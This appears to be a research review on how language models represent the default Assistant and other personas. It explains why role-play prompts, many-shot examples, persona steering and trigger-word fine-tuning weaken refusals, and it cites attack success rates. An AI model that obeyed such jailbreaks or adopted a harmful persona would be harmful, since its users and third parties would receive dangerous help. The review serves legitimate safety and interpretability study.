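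The Assistant and stories overlap little partly because the entropy filter discarded whatever all the settings had in common. But the filter does not explain why role-play shares much more with the Assistant than with stories.

The most informative features were 15 that made the Assistant's traits or identity appear when Danilov and colleagues steered with them. One made a speaker comfort the user and validate their feelings. It was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for each of the four personas, but never in stories. On average, features for the Assistant's behaviour were active in 82% of Assistant samples and 57% of role-play samples. Strengthening them made a persona offer help or ask whether the user had questions, while keeping its own name and identity. With one exception, these features did not affect the characters in stories.

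Some features for the Assistant's identity also remained active during role-play. At layer 9, a feature that introduces the idea of being an AI was active in 99% of the robot's samples and 47% of Poppy's, compared with 21% of stories. At layer 22, a narrower feature for being Gemma, a language model made by Google, was active in 86% of Assistant samples, 68% of the robot's and 11% of Jamy's, but in none of the stories. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role-play persona keeps a core of the Assistant and adds to it, while a character in a story lacks that core.

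The design makes part of this result hard to interpret. In two thirds of each persona's samples, the input differed from the Assistant's only in the system prompt. Jamy and the Assistant were both answering a distressed or excited user, whereas a request for a story doesn't include anyone to comfort. The feature for comforting people may therefore be tied to answering a user rather than to the Assistant in particular. The identity features are better evidence for a shared core, because there is no obvious reason for a dog to resemble a language model. A story in which a character answers the same messages would be a fairer comparison.

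The personas became more distinct in deeper layers. The number of features that all four shared with the Assistant fell from 24 at layer 9 to 20 at layer 17 and 9 at layer 22. Over the same layers, the number of features for tone of voice rose from 5 to 48 and then fell to 36, while the number for particular concepts rose from 2 to 24 and then 42. By layer 17, for example, Jamy had features for hard work and a gritty tone, while Poppy had features for dogs and a childlike tone.

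Jane was the persona closest to the Assistant in style, sharing about twice as many tone and concept features with it as expected by chance. But the features for the Assistant's own traits and identity were strongest in the robot. In this model, the Assistant somewhat resembles a teacher in manner and a machine in nature, so "distance from the Assistant" can mean different things for different characters.

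### Immersive Simulation Mode

In both role-play and stories, the model writes from inside a character, which it usually doesn't do as the Assistant. Danilov and colleagues call this Immersive Simulation Mode and link it to two features at layer 9. One seems to start in-character writing and is active on only 1% to 3% of tokens. The other accompanies a character's speech and stays active over longer stretches. The table gives the share of samples in which each feature was active at least once.

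| Setting | Launch feature | Speech feature |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| Jane | 98.3% | 45.0% |
| The other three personas | 91–100% | 97.5–100% |
| Story on request | 100% | 100% |
| Continuing a story without a request | 20.5% | 100% |

Jane's lower figure for the speech feature fits her similarity to the Assistant, since speaking as her takes less of a performance. The last row distinguishes the two features, because a story already under way needs a speaking character but doesn't need to be started.

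Danilov and colleagues steered the speech feature to see what it does. Without steering, the model had an elven archivist named Lyra adjust her silver spectacles and smooth her velvet robe before greeting the visitor. When they suppressed the feature, she opened with "Okay, hello! I'm Lyra, and I'm the archivist here," and stories began by announcing that a story would follow. The model still performed the task, but it sounded like the Assistant attempting a character. When they strengthened the feature, the model wrote literary prose even if the user had only asked its name.

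The speech feature was active in 4.3% of Assistant samples, although nobody had asked for a character in those samples. The rate varied with the emotion in the user's message, rising to 23% for stress and 16.2% for anger. It was also higher for disgust, fear and helplessness, and was about 6% for playful messages. The feature was active more often when the emotion concerned the user or the Assistant than when it concerned somebody else.

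In some of these replies, Gemma described physical actions as if playing a character. When a user jokingly called it a "wise digital oracle", its reply opened with a description of it adjusting its digital spectacles. Its reply to a user who envied its endless stamina included a soft chuckle. Suppressing the feature restored an ordinary reply in both cases.

However, the 23% includes mild cases, so it is not a rate of bizarre behaviour. In one reply, the model told a stressed user to take a deep breath "with me", as if it could breathe, and then discussed yoga mats. The feature was also weaker in Assistant samples, with an average peak of 68 where it was active, compared with 202 to 341 for the four personas. A brief, weak activation may mean only that the model has adopted some of a character's warmth.

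Danilov and colleagues repeated the analysis on Llama-3.1-8B with separately trained autoencoders. Role-play again shared far more features with the Assistant than stories did. At layer 15, they found a single feature for immersion that was active in nearly all of the role-play and story samples and in none of the Assistant samples.

Llama took more than one emotional message to become immersed. In a small test with simulated users who kept up an intense emotional tone, its immersion feature rose from zero to the usual role-play level by the fourth turn, while Gemma's was high from the start. Neither model's feature rose much in neutral conversations. In three of the twelve emotional conversations with Llama, it repeated safety refusals even though the feature was active, so something else can override immersion.

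### One axis or a shared core?

A single axis suggests that a character replaces the Assistant by degrees, while a shared core suggests that the model adds a character on top of it. The two accounts are easier to compare if one writes a speaker's activation as a sum of parts:

h ≈ s + rA + mI + u

Here s is what every reply has in common, A is the Assistant's own features, I is immersion, and u is whatever is peculiar to the character. The numbers r and m measure how much of the Assistant's features and of immersion a speaker has. For the default Assistant, r is 1, and m and u are close to zero. When researchers average over hundreds of characters, their peculiarities should largely cancel out, which leaves roughly

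Assistant Axis ≈ (1 − r̄)A − m̄I

where r̄ and m̄ are the averages over the characters. The axis would then combine two changes, losing the Assistant's features and gaining immersion.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose A and I are at right angles and have length 1, and the average character keeps 60% of the Assistant's features (r = 0.6) and is fully immersed (m = 1). The axis is then 0.4A − I. A robot that keeps 90% of the Assistant's features and is fully immersed scores 0.36 − 1 = −0.64. A ghost that keeps only 15% of them and is 70% immersed scores 0.06 − 0.7, which is also −0.64. Two very different speakers could therefore have the same position on the axis. On this reading, the axis is useful for summarizing how far a model has moved, but the features are needed to tell what it has kept.

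Danilov and colleagues provide some evidence for this link. They built their own axis from the Assistant to the four personas and steered the model with 11 narrative features, including the two for immersion. At most of the later layers, strengthening a feature moved the activations towards the personas, and suppressing it moved them towards the Assistant. Random features that were equally aligned with the axis moved the activations less. Immersion therefore seems to be part of what such an axis measures, at least in this small model.

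The sum does not show how much of the Assistant remains in an arbitrary character. Lu and colleagues created all their characters with system prompts, so their map includes no characters from stories. Danilov and colleagues studied only four personas, all fairly friendly, in English replies of 50 tokens. A leviathan or a zealot might keep much less of the core than Jamy does.

Both studies also used language models as judges. Danilov and colleagues checked theirs against a person's labels for 191 responses and estimated its accuracy at 92%. They also steered with 150 random directions as a control, and none made the Assistant appear. But sorting the features into types still required interpretation, and the exact counts depend on the filters' thresholds. Neither study tested a frontier model, and Lu and colleagues switched off Qwen's reasoning, so the largest current systems could represent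 the Assistant differently.

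## Why does asking a model to play a character weaken its refusals?

A chat model that refuses a harmful request may answer it if the prompt first gives the model a character to play. A prompt that gets past a model's safety training is called a jailbreak, and one that uses a character to do so is a role-play jailbreak. ChatGPT users began sharing role-play jailbreaks soon after its release in November 2022. One family, known as DAN, became so common that researchers still use it as a standard test. In 2023, Shah and colleagues used a language model to write role-play jailbreaks automatically.

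Lu and colleagues sampled 1,100 combinations of a persona prompt and a harmful question from Shah and colleagues' dataset, which covers 44 categories of harm. Depending on the model, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with the persona prompt and 0.5% to 4.5% of the time with the question alone. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with a person on 91.6% of 200 samples, so its mistakes can't explain such a large gap.

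However, the dataset uses personas that are likely to go along with the request, so these rates don't describe role-play in general. One persona is an environmental extremist who promotes violence. A prompt like this changes who is speaking and also gives the speaker a reason to want the harm.

### How current models fare

Fixed role-play prompts rarely work on recent Claude models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) attacked three of them with 7,826 harmful requests. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

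| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates, including role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| A single persuasive rewrite of the request | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewrites guided by the model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The first row combines six templates, only one of which uses role-play. Franco applied each template to every request, so even if the role-play template produced all the successes, its success rate would be only 1.0% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. The persuasive rewrites sometimes used role-play as well as appeals to authority and hypothetical questions, but Franco gives no separate rate for each technique.

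Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, resisted persuasion least. It was most vulnerable when a request came with a plausible purpose, such as a novelist's need for a violent scene. Part of the difference between the models could come from the attacks, since a different model wrote the ones used against Fable 5.1.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 but was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts, where role-play attacks often place the character.

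Researchers who study why role-play weakens refusals have mostly used models with public weights and 7 to 14 billion parameters. Simple role-play prompts still have a large effect on these models. The mechanism could be different in the models in the table.

### Does the model still register the harm?

The effect has three main explanations. The character may keep the model from recognising the harm, for instance by making a dangerous request look like ordinary fiction. The model may recognise the harm without this leading it to refuse. Or it may be inclined to refuse, but more strongly inclined to stay in character. The last two are compatible, because the inclination to stay in character could be what stops the model from refusing a request it recognises as harmful.

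In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tested whether models still recognize harmful requests during role-play. They wrote four role-play prompts with professional settings, such as historical analysis, and inserted harmful requests into them. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. Across four models, refusal rates for harmful requests ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% without role-play and from 0% to 10.4% with it.

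The researchers then subtracted the models' average activation for the harmless requests from that for the harmful ones. They did this at the request itself and at the tokens that open the assistant's turn, just before the reply. To see how much of the difference survived role-play, they computed

strength = (d_role · d_plain) / (d_plain · d_plain)

where d_plain is the difference without role-play and d_role the difference with it. A strength of 1 means that the difference is as large as before in its original direction, and 0 means that none of it remains in that direction. If d_plain were (2, 0) and d_role were (1.6, 0.5), for example, the strength would be 3.2/4, or 0.8.

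When role-play removed a refusal, the strength in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the reply. When the model refused despite the role-play, the strength at the start of the reply was 0.26 to 0.30. The models therefore still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones while processing them, but had lost much of this distinction by the time they began to answer.

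The comparison is weaker evidence for the second explanation than it seems. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that token, so instructions after the request cannot weaken the distinction there. The result shows that the text before the request leaves the harm recognisable, but later instructions might still change how the model interprets what it has read.

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) provide evidence that covers the whole prompt. They trained a linear probe to detect harmful requests in Falcon-Mamba-7B, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. The training data included both harmful and harmless requests inside jailbreak templates, so the probe could not identify harmful requests just by detecting the templates.

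Whenever the probe detected harm, an intervention strengthened the model's refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues had shown that suppressing this direction can stop a model from refusing. Strengthening it reduced the success rate of role-play attacks from 81.5% to 30.0%. Strengthening it on every prompt, regardless of the probe's output, gave the same rate. The probe therefore seems to have missed few of the attacks that strengthening the direction could stop, which means the activations still carried information about the harm.

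Chowdhury and colleagues cite a 2026 study, *Knowing-but-doing*, in which models complied with harmful role-play requests even when they acknowledged the risks in their written reasoning. Failure to recognise harm is therefore unlikely to be the main reason these models comply.

### How a persona can suppress refusal

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, used steering to test how persona affects refusal. They derived a direction for a compliant persona by comparing a model's activations under instructions to be compliant with its activations under the opposite instructions. When they added this direction at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, the refusal rate on 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

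Zhong and Li classified 56.2% of Llama's steered replies as degenerate, which covers incoherent text and partial leaks, and 42.2% as getting past refusal. Most of the lost refusals therefore did not become useful answers to the harmful requests. The steering evidently disrupted the model's writing as well as its refusals.

The persona direction points only slightly against the refusal direction. Their cosine similarity was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, where −1 would mean exact opposites. Zhong and Li therefore rule out that the persona direction weakens refusals by directly cancelling the refusal direction. But they added the persona direction at three times a reference length, so in Llama it also moved activations against refusal by 3 × 0.18, or 0.54 of that length. Cancellation may still explain part of the effect.

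They also tried to reverse the effect by removing the persona direction from the activations. Removing it at layer 20 restored Llama's refusals to 96.8%, but this is a weak test because they had added the direction at that same layer, so no later layer could respond to it. Removing it at layer 22 was more informative. This restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left them at 1.6%. Removing the persona direction at layer 24 restored refusals only to 49.8%, so it seems to have much of its effect between layers 22 and 24.

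Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts after the model has computed a refusal, at the stage where the refusal would shape the reply. Their evidence is that strengthening the refusal direction at layer 14 hardly increased refusals, while strengthening it at layers 22 and 24 raised them to 65.5%. But they had added the persona at layer 20, so it could not have acted earlier. A written role-play prompt affects activations from the first layer, so it might interfere with refusal sooner.

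Instructions to be compliant are also close to instructions not to refuse, so we can learn little from a direction built from them about what happens when a model plays a character such as a pirate. The experiment still shows that a model can lose its refusals through a change that is mostly separate from the refusal direction.

Bosco and Srinivasan's results for role-play attacks also suggest that more than the refusal direction is involved. Strengthening refusal in Falcon-Mamba left 30.0% of role-play attacks successful, compared with 16.5% of attacks that presented the request as fiction. In Mistral-7B, which uses attention, unlike Falcon-Mamba, the same change did not improve resistance to role-play. Bosco and Srinivasan report that countering role-play attacks requires changes along two directions instead of one, and that this remedy does not generalise to other kinds of attack.

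Strengthening refusal is not always enough to make a model refuse. One possible explanation is simply that the model refuses only when its refusal signal is stronger than the character's influence. Suppose the refusal signal starts at 2 and the character's influence at 5. Raising the signal to 4 isn't enough, and neither is lowering the influence to 3, but with both changes the model refuses because 4 exceeds 3.

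But a character could also block the refusal signal without competing with it. Strengthening the signal would then have little effect while the block remained. Both accounts fit these results, so the results can't show how persona and refusal interact.

### How much of the effect comes from the character?

A role-play prompt usually contains more than a character. Chowdhury and colleagues divided theirs into three parts: a persona with an assignment, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and the answer's format. They tested every combination of these parts with the same requests. The table shows the average rise in harmful answers across the four models.

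| Part added | Already in the prompt | Rise in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Closing instructions | 38.4 percentage points |
| Closing instructions | Scenario | 53.7 percentage points |
| Persona | Scenario and closing instructions | 12.4 percentage points |

The persona added the least, although it may have had less room to make a difference because the other parts already produced many harmful answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, also found that removing a professional role from multi-turn attacks had a moderate effect, lowering the failure rate in Llama 3 8B by 17.8%.

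Chowdhury and colleagues then looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B responsible for the scenario's effect. They ran each request with and without the scenario, and in both runs they kept the closing instructions and left out the persona. In the run with the scenario, they took three attention heads, which are separate units within the attention operation, and replaced their outputs at the tokens that open the reply with those from the run without it. This reduced harmful answers by 56.2 percentage points on requests they had not used to choose the heads. Replacing the outputs of random groups of heads did not have this effect. Inserting the three heads' outputs from the scenario run into a prompt without the scenario raised harmful answers by only 20.5 points, so these heads do not account for the whole effect.

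If staying in character outweighs refusing, these heads might respond to whether the model is acting out a scenario or analysing it. The researchers wrote prompts that differed only in whether they told the model to act or analyse, then moved the heads' outputs from the "act" version to the "analyse" version. Harmful answers fell by 44 to 59 points, which doesn't fit the simple idea that acting makes a model more compliant. Moving outputs between two wordings of "analyse" also changed the number of harmful answers, so the heads respond to wording in some way, and the test did not isolate a commitment to playing the part.

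Some of the other interventions were also less specific than they first appeared. Steering the models as if the scenario were absent reduced harmful answers in all four models, but it also increased refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. Because the steering made the models refuse harmless requests too, the drop in harmful answers does not show that it restored their judgement of harm.

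The mechanism studies therefore best support the second explanation, that these models detect the harm but this detection has too little influence on the reply. A plausible reason is that the character competes with it for influence, but no experiment has yet separated that competition from the effects of the scenario and the instructions.

### Steering towards the Assistant

If role-play weakens safety by moving a model away from its default character, moving it back should strengthen its refusals. Lu and colleagues tested this by steering the three larger models along the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates the default Assistant from other characters. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful answers to the role-play attacks. Steering away slightly increased them, though very strong steering made the text worse.

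In most of the safer replies, the model still answered the question. Asked how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment, Llama in the role of an extremist suggested vandalism and cyber attacks. When steered towards the Assistant, it suggested boycotting the businesses and reporting them to regulators. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models.

Zhong and Li's measurements may explain why. In their two smaller models, the refusal direction was nearly at right angles to the Assistant Axis, with cosine similarities of −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen. Moving a model towards the Assistant would then barely change its activations along the refusal direction. The move could still make replies safer by changing what the speaker tends to recommend. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models and different prompts to find the axis.

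The compliant persona was also nearly at right angles to the axis, with similarities of 0.10 and 0.13. Both values are slightly positive, so steering towards this persona did not move the models away from the Assistant, yet it removed most of Llama's refusals. A model can therefore lose its refusals while its position on the axis barely changes. This is consistent with a helpful assistant becoming too eager to please.

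### Angels, demons and other characters

Role-play attacks usually combine a character with a harmful request, which makes it hard to tell how much distance from the Assistant matters. Lu and colleagues put the character and the request in separate turns. In the first, the model played one of 275 characters and answered one of ten unrelated questions. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful questions from the jailbreak dataset. They tested all 440 questions after each of the 2,750 openings, and compared the model's position on the axis in the first turn with its rate of harmful answers in the second.

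The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second reply was harmful. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so a linear fit on distance would explain about 15% to 27% of the variation. First replies close to the Assistant very rarely led to harmful answers. Further away, the rate depended heavily on the character. For example, a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel, though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

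The formula for a model as a mixture of characters shows how this can happen. Suppose that the Assistant refuses 98% of harmful requests, an angel 95% and a demon 5%, and that a role prompt gives the new character 80% of the weight. The overall refusal rates would be

angel: 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 95% = 95.6%

demon: 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 5% = 23.6%

The Assistant loses the same weight in both cases, but only the demon makes the model much less safe, because the demon has less reason to refuse. These numbers are invented, and the formula doesn't require the character and refusal to compete.

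Even the modest correlation may overstate the effect of distance. If characters far from the Assistant on the list are more often malicious than those close to it, some of the correlation comes from malice. A better test would compare characters with similar morals at different distances, such as a kind teacher and a kind ghost.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, found further evidence that the kind of character matters. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers to everyday questions, written in the voice of an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating assistant. Then they attacked the models with prompts that matched each character. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer gave usable help with the harmful request.

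| Character | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 1% | 76% | 0% | 81% |
| Sycophantic | 0% | 56% | 0% | 45% |
| Hallucinating | 0% | 72% | 0% | 81% |

The same prompts hardly worked on the original models, so a prompt that suits a character is not enough if the model doesn't readily adopt that character. Su and colleagues also trained versions that adopted the character only after a trigger word. Without the trigger, these versions refused 92% to 97% of harmful requests. Their safety training was still largely intact, so the general weakening of refusals that fine-tuning can cause probably doesn't fully explain the increase.

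The hallucinating character was about as dangerous as the evil one, although it was designed to invent facts rather than hurt anyone. Malice is therefore not the only trait that can make a character unsafe. *Researchers get AI ‘drunk’ to expose new cyber security risks in chatbots* (Mackey-Laws, 2026) describes research in which fine-tuning on drunken text made models more likely to answer harmful questions. In both cases, the character is careless about what it says. But fine-tuning changes a model more deeply than a role-play request does, so these results are better evidence of which characters can be unsafe than of how easily a prompt can produce them.

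Leaving the Assistant character therefore explains part of the effect, mostly because it makes harmful answers possible. Much of the rest depends on whether the new character would give them. Neither factor easily explains the professional role-play that Chowdhury and colleagues studied. Analysts and researchers are close to the Assistant on the map of characters, yet the models almost never refused when a scenario and instructions surrounded the request. Nobody has reported where those prompts put the models on the Assistant Axis. If the models stayed close to the Assistant, the prompts worked mainly by changing what the same character considered appropriate, and a method that only detects a change of character would miss them.

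## How do many examples in a prompt change who the model speaks as?

A prompt can introduce a character through examples, without describing one. If a prompt begins with fifty short exchanges in which an assistant answers everyday questions like a ship's captain, and ends with a question about tax, a chat model will probably answer that question like a captain too, even without instructions to do so. Researchers call each exchange a shot, and the use of dozens or hundreds of them in a prompt many-shot prompting. The technique relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task or a manner from examples in the prompt without any change to its parameters.

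If a language model infers which character is speaking, each example reply is evidence. A captain is much more likely than the default Assistant to open an answer about pasta with "Ahoy". One "Ahoy" could be a joke, but fifty in a row are strong evidence that the speaker is a captain. This explanation requires the model to treat the example replies as earlier lines by the speaker whose next line it has to write. It often does, since models rarely detect that someone else wrote their earlier turns, and forged turns can also cause role confusion.

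### The 2024 experiments

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, showed that a long run of examples could override safety training. Their prompts contained invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with requests that a model would normally refuse. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed completely with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. With yes-or-no questions about malign traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all answer as the malign character would.

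Those models are long out of date. The more lasting result is how regularly the effect grew. Anil and colleagues measured the model's surprise, or negative log probability, at a harmful reply. Averaged over many requests, the surprise followed a power law:

surprise ≈ C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly the surprise falls, and K is a floor. With invented values of C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, each fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the surprise, from 4 nats after 4 examples to 2 after 16, 1 after 64 and 0.5 after 256. The probability of the harmful reply rises from 1.8% to 14%, 37% and 61%.

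General safety training raised the starting level but did not reduce α. In the invented case, doubling C would force an attacker to use four times as many examples for the same effect, which delays the attack without stopping it. Anil and colleagues then trained models to respond harmlessly to attacks with up to ten examples, and tested them with up to 30. The starting level again rose and α barely changed. Putting a warning before and after the prompt worked much better. In one test with 205 examples, it cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%, while adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54%. Anil and colleagues did not measure how much the warning would harm ordinary use.

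Performance on harmless tasks such as trivia questions followed the same kind of curve, so the attack probably uses the model's general ability to learn from examples. If so, the attack would be hard to prevent without damaging that useful ability. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also learned faster from the examples.

### Prior odds and accumulated evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the idea that examples are evidence into a formula. They consider two possibilities: the model speaks as a target persona, or it speaks as anything else. The odds of the target persona are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the model has read the examples:

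odds after = odds before × (probability of the replies under the target persona / their probability under the alternative)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which Bigelow and colleagues write as

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

The first term, b, is the log of the prior odds, which is strongly negative for a persona that post-training has made unlikely. The second term is the evidence from N examples, weighted by γ. An ideal reasoner would gain the same amount of evidence from every matching reply, so the total would grow in proportion to N. Language models gain less from each further example, so Bigelow and colleagues multiply N by a discount, N^(−α), which they derive from the power law found in earlier work.

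The log odds then have to become a probability:

P(target persona) = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

Converting log odds to probability produces the sharp change. When the log odds rise from −10 to −8, the probability goes from 0.005% to 0.03%, which nobody would notice in the model's replies. An equal rise, from −1 to 1, takes the probability from 27% to 73%. The curve flattens again near certainty, forming an S shape.

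Steering adds a third term to the sum. Suppose a linear probe can read the persona from an activation h, so that the log odds equal w · h plus a constant. Adding the persona's direction d with strength m changes h to h + md, and the log odds rise by m(w · d). Writing a for w · d gives the full formula:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am

The last term does not depend on the prompt, so Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as changing the prior and examples as changing the evidence.

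The table shows the formula applied to the invented values b = −16, γ = 2 and α = 0.5. In the last column, steering towards the persona adds 4 to the log odds.

| Examples | Evidence | Log odds without steering | Probability without steering | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −16 | 0.00001% | 0.0006% |
| 16 | 8 | −8 | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| 36 | 12 | −4 | 1.8% | 50% |
| 49 | 14 | −2 | 12% | 88% |
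| 64 | 16 | 0 | 50% | 98% |
| 81 | 18 | 2 | 88% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 20 | 4 | 98% | 99.97% |

Without steering, three dozen examples supply three quarters of the evidence needed for even odds, but the persona's probability is still only 1.8%. Someone who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the model was almost immune to the examples. Another 45 examples raise the probability to 88%, although each adds less evidence than the earlier ones did.

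The persona becomes more likely than the alternative when the log odds pass zero. Solving for the number of examples at that point gives

N* = (−(b + am) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

In the invented case, N* is (16/2)², or 64, without steering. Steering towards the persona lowers it to (12/2)², or 36, and equally strong steering away from the persona raises it to 100. A modest change in steering or in the number of examples can therefore change behaviour a lot if the model is close to the switch, but hardly at all if it is far away.

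### How well the formula predicts the switch

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula with five sets of 1,000 statements, one for each persona, and asked models whether each statement was something they would say. Three of the personas are harmful: a psychopath, a Machiavellian and a narcissist. The other two, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning, are not necessarily harmful, but post-training makes their answers unlikely too. Each prompt contained between 0 and 128 questions with the persona's answers, followed by a new question.

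For each model and persona, the researchers measured the probability of the persona's answer at every combination of 25 numbers of examples and 29 steering strengths, averaging over 100 random prompts for each combination. They fitted the four constants to most of the 725 averages, then used them to predict the results at neighbouring steering strengths they had left out.

| Model | Correlation between predicted and actual probabilities | Correlation between predicted and actual switch points |
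|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The formula also worked for Llama 3.1 70B, with a correlation of 0.98 for the probabilities. That model began to match the personas after only a few examples, which fits the earlier finding that larger models learn faster from examples.

Personas that are likely from the start, such as one interested in science or one interested in music, followed the same pattern. The predictions were less accurate for this group, with a correlation of 0.87, but both examples and steering still changed the answers. The effect is therefore not limited to attacks or to characters that post-training suppresses.

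The test is less demanding than the correlations suggest. Bigelow and colleagues left out some steering strengths when fitting the formula, but not numbers of examples, so the results do not show that someone could predict a switch at a model's 80th reply from its first 20. The formula also describes averages over many prompts, and a smooth average could come from gradual changes in every prompt or from sudden changes at different points in different prompts. The formula fails under very strong steering, which pushes the answers towards an even split between yes and no.

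In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) had earlier derived a related formula and compared it with three curves that do not assume Bayesian reasoning. All four fitted about equally well across seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, with average errors of 0.160 to 0.168 as a share of the average probability. The Bayesian formula better predicted a whole curve from its first 5%, with an error of 0.049 compared with 0.062 for the next best, but that test used small models trained on artificial data. Arora and colleagues conclude that real models' behavior is compatible with Bayesian reasoning, which is weaker than showing that the models carry it out.

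### What training can change

Under the Bayesian formula, training can make a model resist a run of examples either by lowering the prior odds of the unwanted character or by reducing the weight of each example. Arora and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that post-training changed only the prior odds. Harmful behaviour became less likely at the start, but enough examples still brought it back. This agrees with the 2024 results and the persona selection model.

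In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) achieved the second kind of change in the same model by fine-tuning it on about 4,000 examples that combined ordinary conversations with many-shot attacks that ended with an appropriate reply. On four sets of attacks, the training made the fall in surprise much less steep and often eliminated it. Harmful replies almost disappeared, even with the longest prompts the model could take. The model could still learn a harmless task from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before.

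Ackerman and Panickssery describe the example replies as coming from a "fake" assistant. Their training may have taught the model that this assistant's lines are weak evidence about the model's own next line, which would amount to lowering γ. But they trained on attacks with up to 65 examples and tested with at most 48, while Anil and colleagues trained with up to ten and tested with up to 30. The disagreement could therefore reflect whether the test prompts were longer than the training prompts. The curve might not stay flat for prompts much longer than those used in training.

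Another approach is consistency training, in which a model learns to respond to a prompt with misleading context as it would without that context. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, applied it to Gemma 3 27B, which can take on the identity of a historical or fictional figure when its prompt contains biographical facts about them. They trained the model with facts about Hitler only, then tested it on 44 figures. Two versions of the method stopped the model from adopting any of the identities, and one of these did so without making its answers worse when the figure was benign. Because the effect extended to 43 figures not used in the consistency training, the model seems to have become less likely to stop speaking as the Assistant in general, so users would also find it harder to evoke a harmless character this way.

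### From narrow examples to broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that examples in a prompt can cause emergent misalignment, as fine-tuning on insecure code can. They explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling the model to prioritise the context made the misalignment stronger. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) that "context" covers several things here. The examples expose the model to harmful text, and they also give it an assistant's behaviour to continue.

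Liu and colleagues separated the two by presenting the same eight answers in different ways. The answers gave either risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. In one version of the prompt, they were an assistant's replies to earlier questions, and the prompt ended where the next reply should begin. In the other, they were excerpts from documents for the model to consult. Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered 64 other questions. Another language model scored the replies, and people checked a sample without knowing which version had produced each reply.

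Misaligned replies were more common with the assistant version, by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 points for sports. With the document version, they stayed below 1%. Some of the questions touched on money or danger, so Liu and colleagues also looked at 35 that did not. On these, the financial examples produced misaligned replies 28.6% of the time when written as an assistant's replies and 1.1% of the time when written as documents. One question came from a person who felt isolated after moving abroad. After the assistant version, the model recommended cutting off the person's social support to force them to adapt. After the document version, it suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

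The persona account can explain this spread as it explains the insecure code result: eight reckless answers make it more likely that the speaker is a reckless adviser, who would be reckless about loneliness too. On this account, varied examples should be stronger evidence for a broadly bad character than narrow ones, and the 2024 experiments support that. Examples of discrimination alone did not get Claude 2.0 to help with deception, while examples from every harmful category except deception worked as well as examples of deception itself. The narrow examples may have failed there because the final question was a harmful request, which safety training targets directly, whereas Liu and colleagues asked harmless questions.

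The account explains the effect of additional examples less well. In Gemini, the gap for financial advice was largest with two to eight examples and shrank in longer prompts because the model refused more often. More evidence for a reckless adviser should never make that adviser less likely. Adding a third possibility would resolve this, because a long run of harmful replies could also be evidence that the prompt is an attack, which the Assistant would refuse. The formula used by Bigelow and colleagues has only two possibilities, so it cannot represent a shift to a third.

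Many models are unaffected. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap, and a set of smaller Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent gap, even with 128 examples. Grok 4.1 showed smaller gaps than Gemini, and Kimi K2.5 showed a weak one after examples of false beliefs.

### Does the model adopt a character or copy a pattern?

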